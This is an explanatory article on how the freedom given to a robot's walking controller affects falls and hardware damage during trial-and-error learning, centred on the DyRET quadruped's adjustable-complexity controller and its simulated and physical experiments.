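# Controller complexity and physical safety when robots learn by trial

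## What a robot risks when it learns by trial

Learning by trial means having a robot attempt a movement, such as walking, many times under varied instructions and keeping the instructions that work best. The instructions come from a controller, the program that turns settings, and sometimes sensor readings, into commands for the robot's motors. Engineers use the method because good walking programs are hard to write by hand, and because a robot that can relearn its walk can adapt to new ground or a damaged leg. Some attempts go badly, which wastes a little computing time in a simulator but can make a physical robot fall and crack a part.

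The controller's freedom partly determines how often attempts go badly. A controller limited to a few cautious movements will seldom topple the robot, but it may never produce a fast gait (a repeating pattern of leg movements that carries the robot along). More freedom lets the controller reach better gaits but also gives the robot many more ways to fall over. Because a physical robot can make only a limited number of attempts, engineers have to decide how much freedom to allow, and when.

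### The learning loop

A four-legged robot might have a controller with three settings: step length, foot height, and steps per second. A search program proposes a value for each. In each trial, the robot walks for several seconds with those values while sensors record how far it travels and how much it shakes. A formula turns the recordings into a score, and the program uses the scores so far to propose the next values. When time runs out, the engineers keep the best-scoring set.

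*A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) fits most methods of this type into one such loop, which searches for the list of settings, θ, with the highest average score, J(θ). The average matters on hardware because identical settings can score differently on two runs if, for example, a foot slips or a motor has warmed up. A search may therefore have to repeat each candidate several times to estimate its average score reliably.

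The methods differ mainly in how they pick the next θ. Some use the scores directly, while others fit a model to past trials and use it to choose the next one. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model this way, is a common choice for walking robots. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (Eiben, 2021) describes learning more generally as a search through all possible controller configurations for a given body, which any search algorithm could in principle carry out.

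### Four sources of expressiveness

Controller complexity, or expressiveness, is the range of behaviour a controller can produce. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues consider a controller expressive enough for a task if its best parameter values score within an acceptable margin of the best score any controller could achieve. They weigh this against ease of search, which generally improves with fewer parameters. One of their examples is a hand-designed controller for getting hold of a ball, which had four parameters and took 672 trials to tune. But nobody knows how much better a more expressive controller would have done, and the design is of little use for other tasks.

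The most obvious way to make a controller more expressive is to give it more parameters. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (2018) tested two versions of one walking controller for ATRIAS, a two-legged robot weighing about 64 kg. The search tuned all nine parameters in one version and only five in the other, with the remaining four set by hand.

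It also matters how wide a range of values the search may use for each controller parameter. Letting step length vary from 0 to 30 cm, rather than from 10 to 15 cm, allows more gaits without adding a parameter.

The family of functions that the controller can compute also matters. A formula that moves each foot around an oval will do so at any setting, while a curve through freely placed points, or a neural network, can move the foot along paths very unlike any oval.

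A controller may also use feedback, so that its commands can change with the lean of the body or the speed of travel. Without feedback, the robot repeats the same leg movements even if it has begun to tip.

These four need not increase together. *Evolving Robots on Easy Mode* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2019) varies only the parameter ranges of a controller for DyRET, a four-legged robot at the University of Oslo, and keeps the number of parameters fixed. The ATRIAS controller has at most nine free parameters, yet it uses measurements of the torso's lean and the body's speed to place the next foot, whereas a controller with hundreds of parameters could run without sensors. Feedback widens what a robot can do and may also let it recover from a stumble, so more feedback could well mean fewer falls. A wider range of step lengths seems unlikely to help in the same way. We therefore learn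 rather little about a controller's risk from knowing only that it is "more complex" than another.

### How trials damage a robot

On some robots, mechanical failure stops an experiment before falls do, although falls are the more obvious hazard. *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013) reports that Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology, could walk for more than eight hours with a preprogrammed controller. Something broke about every half hour while a learning program refined a gait, and every five minutes when the program learned from scratch.

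Foam pads softened the robot Leo's falls, and the part that usually failed was a gearbox. Gear teeth have a little slack between them, so they separate and knock together again each time the motor's torque changes direction. Meijdam assumed that each knock shortens the life of the gearbox's final aluminium gear. A learning program that starts with near-random commands causes many such knocks.

Meijdam separates the stress caused by random jitter in the commands from two other kinds. Walking itself puts stress on the robot at every step. The robot must also get into some harmful situations before the program can learn to avoid them, and the robot Leo needed roughly 5,000 falls to learn a stable gait. Only the stress from jitter seems avoidable without hindering learning.

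Reducing one kind of damage can make another worse. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, simulated Leo with several ways of trying new actions. Keeping each motor command close to the previous one cut gear fatigue drastically but led to about 2.5 times as many falls as always taking the action with the highest estimated value. Adding slowly drifting noise to the commands gave the best walking score but about eight times as many falls. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on the real Leo because the damage would have continued. The term "incautious trial" covers both hazards. It means a trial whose movements carry a high chance of a fall, a collision or an overloaded part, and it implies nothing about intention.

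Damage can also spread through the robot. In *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET* (2019), Nygaard, Nordmoen and colleagues in Oslo report that sudden shocks and steady high loads both travel through the frame and break the next weakest part, so strengthening the part that broke often just moved the break elsewhere. Small fractures and creep, the slow deformation of a material under load, are harder to spot than large cracks, so a robot can go on collecting scores after its body has changed.

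Heat has a similar effect. DyRET's joints perform worse as the motors warm up, so a gait tried late in a session may score below an equally good one tried at the start. For this reason, Nygaard and colleagues advise against testing candidates in the same order every time. Heat can do more harm when a servo (a motor unit that drives a joint to a commanded angle) stalls against an obstacle or the robot's own weight, because it keeps drawing current without turning and nearly all of that energy becomes heat. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a robot that overloads its power system may stop working altogether.

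### Small budgets, simulators and bad starts

Time, money and wear together set the evaluation budget, the number of trials an experiment can run. In *Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach*, Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues write that thousands of trials on hardware may be impractical because the trials are slow, they wear the robot until somebody has to repair it, and a randomly varied controller can send abnormal motor signals that crash the robot.

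An ATRIAS trial lasted between 30 seconds and a minute, but parts of the robot often malfunctioned between trials, especially when the search had been sampling unstable controllers. The team had to stop for repairs, so a typical run had only ten trials, or twenty for some methods. For Cassie, another two-legged robot, *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2022) used 8,000 trials in simulation and 30 on the robot, where each took less than a minute. The DyRET group has worked with 64 or 128 trials.

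Robot arms can sometimes run far more trials. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues cite a project that collected about 800,000 grasps in two months with 6 to 14 arms running in parallel, and they find it hard to imagine the same with a farm of humanoids. In *Online Learning of Bipedal Walking Stabilization*, Missura and Behnke (2015) judged most learning methods of the time unsuitable for a humanoid learning on its own hardware, because of the destructive exploratory motions and the number of repetitions involved.

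Simulation can help when a robot can run only a few physical trials, but it is imperfect because of the reality gap, the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the physical robot. Friction, play in the joints and motor behaviour are all difficult to model exactly. The ATRIAS team measured the gap by trying random settings of the five-parameter controller. About 27.5% of the settings produced walking in simulation, compared with 10 out of 100 on the robot, so most settings that worked in simulation would have made the robot fall.

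A search can also fail at the start. It progresses by building on better candidates and discarding worse ones, so it has no direction if the first candidates all fail about equally. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) traces it to flat regions in the score, where changing the settings makes no visible difference. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) explains that the search drifts in such regions.

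ATRIAS came close to this with nine parameters. With all 100 random settings tried, the robot failed to follow the schedule of changing speeds set for the five-parameter version. The team switched to a constant speed, and the robot then walked with 3 settings in 100. Their scoring formula helped somewhat because it penalised every fall heavily, but less the further the robot had got, so two falls could still rank differently. Without a graded penalty, each early failure on hardware adds wear and yields almost no information.

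### Why more freedom may mean more incautious trials

Risky trials are probably more common with an expressive controller, mainly because a smaller share of its settings is likely to be safe. Safe settings tend to lie near movements that engineers already know to work, and making the controller more expressive mostly adds settings further away. *Sample Efficient Optimization for Learning Controllers for Bipedal Locomotion* (2016) cites an experiment by Calandra and colleagues on a small two-legged robot with an eight-parameter controller, in which only about 1% of the possible settings produced walking.

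A larger search space also usually takes more trials to explore, so the number of bad trials would grow even if their proportion stayed the same. Nygaard and colleagues warn that a complex controller may need more trials than are practical without a simulator.

The score may also push the search towards falls. A robot scored on speed will tend to do better with longer steps and faster legs, up to the point where it falls, and wide ranges let the search get closer to that point or past it. This is more an inference than a measured result, and it depends on what the score counts. The DyRET team scores stability as well as speed, and the ATRIAS formula penalizes falls heavily. Both should hold the search back somewhat.

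Adding parameters to a controller can quickly shrink the share of safe settings, even if no single parameter becomes more dangerous. As a toy example, suppose each parameter is safe over 90% of its range, independently of the others, and a trial is safe only if every parameter is. A random setting of d parameters is then safe with probability 0.9^d. With 4 parameters, that is 66%, so about 22 of 64 random trials would be unsafe. With 16 parameters, it is 19%, so about 52 would be unsafe.

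Widening the parameter ranges can also make trials less safe. If a controller has 4 parameters and every range doubles without adding any safe values, each parameter is safe over 45% of its range. A random setting is then safe with probability 0.45^4, or about 4%, so about 61 of 64 trials are unsafe. That is more than with 16 parameters and the original ranges.

The ATRIAS figures allow a rough check, although they count settings that walked, and a robot can walk while wearing out its gears. If 27.5% of random settings walk in simulation with five parameters, then under the model each parameter is right over about 77% of its range. Nine such parameters would give just under 10%, and the simulator gave 8% on the same speed schedule. On the physical robot, the 10% success rate with five parameters implies 1.6% with nine, which is compatible with the observed 0 in 100. I would not rely on this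 agreement, because it rests on one controller and the four extra parameters could easily have been much more or much less sensitive than the first five.

The model also leaves out interactions between parameters, which matter on a real robot. A long step may be safe at a slow rhythm but topple the robot at a fast one, in which case neither parameter has a safe range that holds regardless of the other. Nygaard and colleagues saw a similar interaction that affected performance rather than safety. In simulation, the best value for one coordinate of the foot's path was near the top of its range when the ranges were half open and near the bottom when they were fully open, most likely because the other parameters could vary more. Interactions can make the true share of safe settings larger or smaller than 0.9^d.

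A search also uses its failed trials to choose later ones. How much this helps depends on the information the search starts with. With knowledge from a simulator, Bayesian optimisation found a walking setting for the five-parameter ATRIAS controller within three trials in all five runs. Without that knowledge, it found one within ten trials in only three of five runs. Random draws with a 10% success rate would find one within ten trials about 65% of the time, so the search without simulator knowledge had no visible advantage in finding a first walking gait, though five runs are too few to be sure.

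Built-in structure can keep a large parameter space fairly safe. The DyRET controller moves all the feet on the ground in the same direction at the same speed, lifts one leg at a time and keeps a wide stance, whatever its parameter values. Valsalam and colleagues build structure into neural networks. Their search starts with four identical network modules, one for each leg, and loosens the symmetry step by step, so it favours coordinated gaits even though the network has many adjustable weights. Structure doesn't remove all the risk, though. With DyRET's parameter ranges half open, the robot fell several times and needed repairs, while with narrower ranges it had no falls or damage.

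## The DyRET controller: one number sets how far a gait may vary

The Oslo team built DyRET, the Dynamic Robot for Embodied Testing, to study robots that change their own bodies. It can lengthen or shorten its legs between trials, but its controller matters more for the trade-off between freedom and falls. One number, which the team calls controller complexity, sets how widely the gait may vary. At 0% the search can choose only from cautious gaits, while at 100% it has a very wide range, including some gaits that look nothing like ordinary walking. The rest of the controller stays the same, so the effect of extra freedom is easier to see than it would be if two unrelated controllers were compared.

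### A robot that falls easily

DyRET weighs about 5 kg and stands between 60 and 73 cm tall, depending on its leg length. *Self-Modifying Morphology Experiments with DyRET* (2018) describes five joints in each leg. Three rotate, each driven by a servo, and two slide to change the lengths of the upper and lower leg. The sliding joints move only about 1 mm per second, far too slow to help with a step, so the gait depends on the 12 rotating joints.

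DyRET's legs hang below its body like a dog's, not out to the sides like a spider's. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* that the narrow stance and high centre of gravity make such a robot much more likely to fall sideways. DyRET has to stay on its feet from the first trial, whereas a spider-like robot can start by crawling and work up to walking as it learns, as Nygaard (2020) notes in *Legging It*, his doctoral thesis on DyRET.

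Nygaard expected the robot to go through many bad gaits, so he preferred parts that break suddenly to parts that wear out slowly. Replacing a part that broke suddenly makes the robot walk as it did before, and the experiment can continue. Slow wear changes the robot's walk over many trials, and replacing the worn part may then change it so much that the experiment has to start again. Servos also wear out faster near their limits, so he kept the weight down with carbon fibre, aluminium and 3D-printed parts. The servos accounted for about $4,300 of the $6,500 that the parts cost in 2018. In later experiments, described in *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020), Nygaard, Martin and colleagues stopped to let the robot cool whenever a servo passed 60°C.

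### Why the team replaced its first controller

The robot's first controller, from 2016, had seven parameters, all of them easy to picture. Step length and step height set the size of the foot's path. A smoothing parameter stretched the front of the path so the foot landed at a shallower angle and with less impact. A fourth parameter set the number of steps per second, and the other three controlled the timing and size of a balancing lean.

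This controller suited searches with few trials, since 32 were enough to find a stable gait when the team scored gaits on stability alone. But its few parameters did not make it safe under every score. When the team scored gaits on speed alone, the search ended with gaits that were very likely to fall, which is some evidence that a speed score pushes a search towards falls.

By 2018 the controller had an eighth parameter, lift duration, and wider ranges that allowed steps of up to 300 mm and up to two steps per second. Together those maximums would give a speed of 36 m per minute. Nygaard and colleagues thought the robot might damage itself trying to reach such speeds, so they capped the product of step length and frequency at 10 m per minute. The cap still allowed long steps at a low frequency and short steps at a high one.

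The same controller was too restrictive for other work. According to Nygaard, it could not represent the more unusual gaits that difficult ground requires. In simulation, where trials are easy to run, the search stopped improving after a minute or two, so most of the available computing power was of no use. The team also had a lower-level controller, but it needed so many trials to find a stable gait that they used it only in simulation.

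The 2019 controller was meant to cover both uses with one design. In their account of lessons from the robot, Nygaard and colleagues write that a team could instead get similar performance by thinking carefully about complexity early on, or could use a complex controller in simulation and a simpler one on the robot. The main benefit of the adjustable design is that a team doesn't have to guess the right complexity before it knows what the robot will be doing.

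### How the controller produces a step

The 2019 controller has 16 parameters. Eleven shape the path that each foot follows, and five set the timing and balance.

The foot's path is a closed loop through five control points. Nygaard and colleagues join the points with a cubic Hermite spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that passes through every point. Two of the points are on the ground, one where the foot lands and one where it lifts off. Between them the foot moves backwards in a straight line, which pushes the body forwards. Each ground point therefore needs only one number, its position along the length of the robot. The other three points guide the foot through the air back to the front. Each needs three numbers, for its lengthwise position, sideways position and height, so the path has 2 + 9 = 11 parameters. All four legs follow the same path at different times, and the left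 and right legs mirror each other's sideways movements.

Frequency sets how many times per second each foot goes round the loop, and lift duration sets the share of each loop that the foot spends in the air. At one step per second and a lift duration of 20%, a foot has 0.2 seconds to swing forwards and 0.8 seconds to push back.

The remaining three parameters control the balancing lean, or "wag". When one foot is in the air, the other three form a triangle on the ground, and a slow-moving robot stays upright only while its centre of mass is above that triangle. DyRET's legs are heavy compared with its body, so the controller leans the body away from whichever leg is in the air. It does this by adding the same offset to the target positions of all four feet. The sideways offset at time t is

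W = (A/2) × tanh(3 × sin(2π(t/T + φ)))

where T is the length of one gait cycle, A is the amplitude and φ shifts the lean earlier or later. A plain sine wave would sway the body gently from side to side. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, flattens the peaks of the wave, so the body moves across quickly and then stays there, with at least 90% of its full lean for about two-thirds of the time. The lengthwise wag has the same form but repeats twice per cycle, to match the order in which the legs lift.

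The loop and the wag together give a target position for each foot. The controller then uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that would put the foot there. For example, if the upper leg has length a, the lower leg has length b, and the foot should be a distance r from the top of the upper leg, then the knee angle k satisfies cos k = (a² + b² − r²) / 2ab. The calculation uses the current leg lengths, so the same foot path can work with long or short legs.

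The servos move toward these angles, but the controller gets no feedback about where the feet actually are or how far the body is leaning. Nygaard lists this as a limitation.

### Safeguards that apply at every setting

The controller always lifts the legs in the same order, one at a time, while moving the grounded feet in unison and keeping a wide stance. There is enough time for separate lifts because each lasts at most 20% of the cycle. The four lifts therefore take up at most 80%, and the robot has all four feet on the ground for the rest.

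Nygaard and colleagues define the gait by foot positions rather than joint angles largely because of these rules. They doubted that a controller based on joint angles would be robust enough on this robot at low complexity. It is much easier to make three feet move backwards together by controlling foot positions than by controlling nine separate angles.

The controller also prevents unusable paths. When the parameter ranges are wide, the search could place the "front" ground point behind the "back" one, and the robot would then push itself the wrong way. The controller sorts these two points so that the foot always moves backwards along the ground. It orders the three air points to make the shortest loop, which stops the path from crossing itself. Every combination of parameter values therefore gives a usable path, and none has to be discarded before testing.

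The safeguards coordinate the legs but don't directly limit how hard the motors work, so a usable path can still be dangerous. With the full ranges, the controller could command a foot to move 300 mm forwards in 5% of a cycle lasting two-thirds of a second, an average speed of 9 m per second. DyRET's servos almost certainly can't move the foot that fast, so it would still be in the air when the robot needed to stand on it. The 2019 robot had stronger servos in the lower two rotating joints of each leg, which may have partly made up for this.

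Nygaard and colleagues point out that the path is only a command and that the real foot may move quite differently. The difference can help, because the motors and the weight of the leg round off the path's corners. Some paths that look strange to an engineer may therefore produce smoother walking than expected.

### How the ranges widen

DyRET's search is an evolutionary algorithm. It makes slightly altered copies of a small population of candidates and keeps the copies that score well. In terms borrowed from biology, the genotype is the list of numbers that the algorithm stores and alters, and the phenotype is what those numbers produce, here the parameter values of a gait.

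Each number in DyRET's genotype lies between 0 and 1. The genotype-phenotype mapping converts it to a parameter value, with 0 at the bottom of that parameter's range, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the top. Changing the complexity changes the ranges but not the genotype.

Each range starts from a default value that the team considered safe, with a minimum range around it. As complexity c goes from 0 to 100%, the range widens linearly until it reaches the full range:

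width(c) = minimum range + c × (full range − minimum range)

The front ground point has a minimum range of 50 and a full range of 300, presumably in millimetres given the robot's size. At 20% complexity, the range is 50 + 0.2 × 250 = 100 mm wide. The table gives the range at four complexity settings and the position that a stored value of 0.1 would produce at each. Positive positions are further forward.

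| Complexity | Width of range | Range | Position for a stored value of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 mm | 25 to 75 mm | 30 mm |
| 20% | 100 mm | 0 to 100 mm | 10 mm |
| 50% | 175 mm | −37.5 to 137.5 mm | −20 mm |
| 100% | 300 mm | −150 to 150 mm | −120 mm |

The default position, 50 mm, isn't in the middle of the full range, so above 60% complexity the allowed range can't stay centred on it. In the table, a range that reaches a limit slides inwards. This is an assumption, but it fits the ranges that Nygaard and colleagues used in 2020. Lift duration has a default of 17.5% and a limit of 20%. A centred range 7 percentage points wide would run from 14% to 21%, but they used 13% to 20%.

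Most of the other 2020 ranges also match the formula at 20% complexity, although the paper doesn't give a percentage. For example, the front ground point could vary from 0 to 100 mm, and the wag could be up to 14 mm. The main exceptions are the sideways positions, whose ranges were 25 mm wide instead of the 10 mm the formula gives. The team seems to have settled on roughly 20% for later work on the physical robot.

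The controller has 16 parameters at every setting, so "complexity" here means the width of their ranges. At exactly 0%, four of the path parameters have a range of zero and can't vary. These are the sideways positions of the three air points and the lengthwise position of the middle one. The genotype still contains a number for each, but changing it has no effect until the complexity rises above zero.

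Wider ranges also make each alteration larger. The algorithm alters every number in a copied genotype by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one-sixth of the range. For the front ground point, that is about 8 mm at 0% complexity, 17 mm at 20%, 29 mm at 50% and 50 mm at 100%. Altered copies of a gait that walks well will therefore differ from it much more at 50% complexity than at 20%, and will probably be more likely to fall. Some of the added risk at high complexity could come from these larger alterations rather than from the wider ranges themselves. A search with smaller alterations might explore the same ranges with fewer falls.

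A wider range is not always more dangerous. The wag, which is meant to keep the robot upright, has a default amplitude of zero and can reach only 5 mm at 0% complexity, compared with 27.5 mm at 50%. The most cautious setting therefore also restricts a movement that could prevent falls. Frequency has no default value or minimum range, which suggests that the search could use the full range of 0.25 to 1.5 steps per second even at 0%.

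### How much larger the search becomes

Multiplying the range widths of all 11 path parameters gives the volume of the space that the search can explore, which is one measure of the added freedom. Nygaard and colleagues do not calculate this volume, but it can be worked out from the ranges they list.

| Path parameters | Number | Width at 20% | Width at 50% | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
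| Both ground points, and lengthwise positions of the first and third air points | 4 | 100 mm | 175 mm | 1.75⁴ ≈ 9.4 |
| Lengthwise position of the middle air point | 1 | 60 mm | 150 mm | 2.5 |
| Sideways positions of the air points | 3 | 10 mm | 25 mm | 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 |
| Heights of the air points | 3 | 22 mm | 40 mm | 1.82³ ≈ 6.0 |

Multiplying the last column gives about 2,200, which is how many times larger the volume is at 50% complexity than at 20%. Each of the 11 ranges only about doubles, but doubling all of them multiplies the volume by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Going from 50% to 100% multiplies it by roughly another 740.

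The ranges at 20% lie entirely inside the ranges at 50%, so the cautious paths are still available at the higher setting, but the search is very unlikely to start with one. A random path at 50% has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of falling within the 20% ranges. If the first generation has eight random candidates, the chance that at least one does is about 0.4%.

The robot fell several times in random trials at 50%, but it would have fallen in nearly every trial if every path outside the 20% ranges caused a fall. Many of the added paths must therefore be walkable, so the robot isn't 2,200 times more likely to fall.

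Volume also doesn't reflect how much each parameter affects the risk of falling. The sideways positions account for the largest factor in the table, 15.6, but moving a foot 12.5 mm to either side while it is in the air may have little effect on balance. Doubling the maximum frequency would only about double the volume but could well cause far more falls.

The space also contains duplicates. At 100% complexity, the three air points all have the same ranges, as do the two ground points. The controller sorts the points, so swapping values within either group gives the same path. The air points can be ordered in six ways and the ground points in two, so each path appears 12 times. The number of different gaits therefore grows somewhat more slowly than the volume, though 12 is small next to a factor of several hundred.

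### Choosing the default values and limits

Somebody still has to choose the default value, minimum range and full range for each parameter. Nygaard and colleagues recommend spending the most effort on the defaults and minimum ranges, because these largely determine how well the controller performs at low complexity. They should be conservative values that work acceptably in all environments, even if they aren't the best in any.

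The team advises against centring the ranges on the best gait found by a search in simulation. Such a gait would probably do badly once the ground or the robot changed, and if nothing is going to change, the engineers might as well use that gait directly. The team chose DyRET's defaults before running any searches, using standard robotics techniques and their experience with the robot. Several defaults turned out to be far from optimal, which the team accepts in exchange for a setting that is safe almost anywhere.

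Nygaard and colleagues advise making the full ranges a little too wide rather than too narrow, because the search can never reach gaits outside them. A range that is too wide wastes some trials on values that are never useful, but a good algorithm should eventually move away from those values. In the 2020 work, they also caution against removing parts of a range just because no good gait has used them so far, since another surface or task may need them.

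This advice makes most sense in simulation. On the robot, "eventually" may take longer than the budget allows. The team would presumably respond by keeping the complexity low on hardware, so that the gait cannot reach the outer parts of the full range.

That only partly solves the problem, because the full range also affects the width at every setting above 0%. If the team had given the front ground point a full range of 400 mm instead of 300 mm, its width would have been 120 mm instead of 100 mm at 20% complexity, and 225 mm instead of 175 mm at 50%. An engineer who sets generous full ranges therefore needs a lower percentage on the robot to be equally cautious. A setting of 20% on DyRET is also a poor guide to what 20% would mean on another robot, because its engineers would have chosen different limits.

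## The DyRET experiments: falls, damage and the number of trials

Nygaard and colleagues tested the adjustable controller in simulation and then on DyRET. They simulated more than 200,000 trials at each complexity, enough to work out which setting gives the best gaits for a given number of trials. The real robot walked only 192 trials at each of three settings, and trials at the widest setting damaged it.

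### How the team scored the simulated gaits

The task was deliberately easy. The simulated robot had to walk straight ahead on a flat floor with medium friction. Each trial ended when it had covered 1 m or after 10 seconds. The speed score counted only forward distance, so sideways movement added nothing to it. The stability score came from a simulated motion sensor and combined the variation in the body's acceleration with the variation in its tilt. A perfectly steady robot would score 0, and shakier gaits scored further below 0.

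These goals conflict because a robot is steadiest when it doesn't move. The team therefore used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the two scores separate. It ranks a gait lower if another gait is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The gaits that no other gait beats in this way form the Pareto front, a range of compromises from slow and steady to fast and shaky. When the algorithm must choose between gaits of equal rank, it keeps those that differ most from their neighbours, which spreads the front out. An engineer can pick a compromise after the search has finished.

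To compare fronts, the team used the hypervolume, a single score for the whole set of gaits. With two goals, it is an area measured from the point where speed is zero and stability is −1. A gait with a speed of 10 m per minute and a stability of −0.2 covers an area of 10 × 0.8 = 8. A slower, steadier gait, with a speed of 5 m per minute and a stability of −0.1, adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, for a total of 8.5.

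Falls during the search don't reduce the hypervolume. A search that found an excellent gait after 60 falls would score as well as one that found the same gait with none. A high hypervolume therefore means that the final gaits are good, and falls need to be counted separately.

### The best complexity depends on the budget

The team ran 25 simulated searches of 8,192 trials at each complexity, and each search took about 11 hours. Searches at low complexity levelled off sooner, but at a lower hypervolume. After all 8,192 trials, results improved with complexity up to 40%, but not beyond. Searches at 100% took considerably longer to reach a typical result no better than at 40 or 50%, and their results varied more.

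The ranking changed when the team compared the settings after fewer trials. With 64 or 128 trials, the numbers the team had used on hardware, 10% complexity gave the highest hypervolume. About 30% was best with 512 or 2,048 trials, and anything from 40 to 100% was best with 8,192.

The best setting moves because the result of a search depends both on how good the available gaits are and on how close the search gets to the best of them:

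hypervolume after n trials = ceiling(c) − shortfall(c, n)

The ceiling is the best hypervolume possible at complexity c, and the shortfall is how far below it the search remains after n trials. Raising the complexity can't lower the ceiling, because the wider ranges still contain every cautious gait. But it tends to increase the shortfall, because the search space and the random alterations both grow and the starting gaits are worse on average. Extra trials reduce the shortfall but don't change the ceiling.

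In a hypothetical example, a cautious controller has a ceiling of 8 and a freer one has a ceiling of 10. After 64 trials, the cautious controller might be 1 short of its ceiling and the freer one 5 short, so the cautious one leads by 7 to 5. After 8,192 trials, both are close to their ceilings, and the freer controller leads by about 10 to 8.

In the DyRET simulations the ceiling stopped rising at around 40%, probably because walking straight on a flat floor doesn't require unusual gaits. The position where the foot leaves the ground, for example, stayed close to its conservative default even when the search could use the full range. Nygaard and colleagues expect high complexity to be more useful on more difficult ground or when tasks change. That would raise the best setting for long searches, but a search with only 64 trials might still do better with narrow ranges, since wide ranges would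 still give it just as much space to cover.

Damage plays no part in this argument, so a low complexity would be the better choice for 64 trials even on an unbreakable robot.

### The population size changed too

In the simulated searches, the population, or number of gaits in each generation, grew with the complexity, which complicates the comparison. After some trial and error, the team settled on a population of 8 at 0% complexity and 64 at 100%. They scaled the size linearly in between and rounded it to the nearest power of two. This rule gives the following figures.

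| Complexity | Population | Generations in 64 trials | Generations in 8,192 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 10 and 20% | 16 | 4 | 512 |
| 30, 40 and 50% | 32 | 2 | 256 |
| 100% | 64 | 1 | 128 |

At 100% complexity, the first generation uses up a budget of 64 trials. That generation is random, so the algorithm has no chance to improve anything, whereas at 0% the same budget allows eight generations. This difference must explain some of the poor performance of high complexity on small budgets. Nygaard and colleagues accept that it obscures the results to a degree, but argue that a population small enough for the shortest searches would have given a very unrealistic picture of the longest ones.

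Comparing only the settings with the same population size avoids most of the problem. The searches at 30, 40 and 50% complexity all used 32 gaits per generation. About 30% was best at 2,048 trials, while 40 and 50% were best at 8,192. The best complexity therefore seems to rise with the number of trials even when the population size stays the same. Neighbouring settings often gave similar results, though, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

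### Falls and repairs on the robot

For the hardware test, the team ran three searches each at 0, 20 and 50% complexity. Every search had 64 trials, in eight generations of eight gaits, so differences in population size can't explain the results. The team picked 20% because it was one of the two best settings in simulation for this budget, and 50% because it was the highest they felt confident using without an excessive risk of damage. They didn't test 75 or 100% on hardware, so how DyRET would have fared at those settings is unknown.

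The robot never fell at the 0% or 20% setting, and nothing broke. Both settings produced good gaits, and the team found no clear difference in hypervolume between them. At 50%, the hypervolume was considerably lower, as it had been in simulation, and the gaits were more extreme. The robot fell several times, and the team had to interrupt the searches repeatedly to repair it.

Higher speeds probably explain only part of the difference. The longest stride allowed was 200 mm at 0% complexity and about 288 mm at 50%. If the search could use the same step frequencies at both settings, as the published ranges suggest, the fastest commanded gait at 50% was only about 44% faster than at 0%. The shape of the step could change far more. One of the points that guide the foot through the air could be as low as 10 mm above the ground at 50%, compared with 19 mm at 20%. A foot that swings forward that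 low could easily catch on the floor, especially if the leg lags behind its commanded position.

The repairs needed at high complexity also make it hard to run a search on a physical robot for long enough that high complexity becomes an advantage. In simulation, 50% complexity needed between 2,048 and 8,192 trials to catch up with about 30%. Each trial in Nygaard and colleagues' 2020 experiments took about 30 seconds, including cooling and resetting the robot, so 8,192 trials would take about 68 hours. If "several" repairs means three in 192 trials, the same rate over 8,192 trials would mean 128 repairs. The rate would probably fall as the search moved away from bad gaits, but even a quarter as many repairs would be a lot for one search.

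### How strong the hardware evidence is

Nygaard and colleagues describe the hardware test as preliminary and say that the small number of trials and the noise rule out a definite conclusion. They did not publish an exact count of falls. The lack of falls at low complexity is encouraging, but it is based on only 192 trials per setting. If a robot fell in one of every 100 trials on average, and the trials were independent, it would still have about a 15% chance of completing 192 trials without a fall.

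Luck could also explain the contrast with 50%, depending on how the falls were spread over the searches. Gaits in one search descend from one another, so a single bad family of gaits could cause several falls. If all the falls happened in one of the nine searches, there was a one in three chance that it would be one of the 50% searches. If all three of the 50% searches had falls and none of the other six did, the probability of that happening by chance would be only 1 in 84. The published account doesn't give the number of falls in each search, which would have settled the matter.

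The repairs could also have lowered the scores at 50%. A gait may score badly mainly because the leg it was tried on was slightly damaged or newly repaired. Nygaard and colleagues warn that nobody can replicate a real-world experiment perfectly because the components keep changing. The order of the nine searches matters too, because wear would lower the scores of whichever setting came last, but the 2019 paper doesn't report that order. However, the 50% setting also did worse in simulation, where nothing wears out, so wear and repairs are unlikely to account for the whole drop in score. The falls can't be checked in the same way, because the team published no fall counts from the simulator either.

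A more basic objection is that the low settings were safe by design. The team centred the ranges on values they already believed to be safe, then found that the robot stayed upright near those values. This mostly confirms that the engineers chose safe values, not that narrow ranges are safe in general. Narrow ranges around a bad default would give a bad gait in almost every trial.

The objection is fair, but the result wasn't guaranteed, because the defaults were set before the searches and could have been wrong. Most of the path's ranges are about twice as wide at 20% as at 0%, and the robot still didn't fall, so the safe region extends some way beyond the defaults. The starting point is also realistic, since engineers who build a walking robot usually know at least one cautious gait and need to find out how far the search can safely stray from it. For DyRET, that limit is somewhere between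 20% and 50%, and the team tested no values in between.

The answer would probably differ for another robot or another floor. A low robot with its legs spread wide might tolerate 50%. On loose or uneven ground, DyRET might fall even with its default gait, and narrowing the ranges would then only keep the search close to a gait that no longer works.

### Separating the goal from the complexity

All the 2019 searches had the same two goals, so the choice of goals can't explain why the robot fell at 50% and not at 20%. In 2016 the team had instead kept the controller the same and changed the goal. That study, which Nygaard includes in his thesis, used the first version of the robot, with fixed-length legs, and the original seven-parameter controller.

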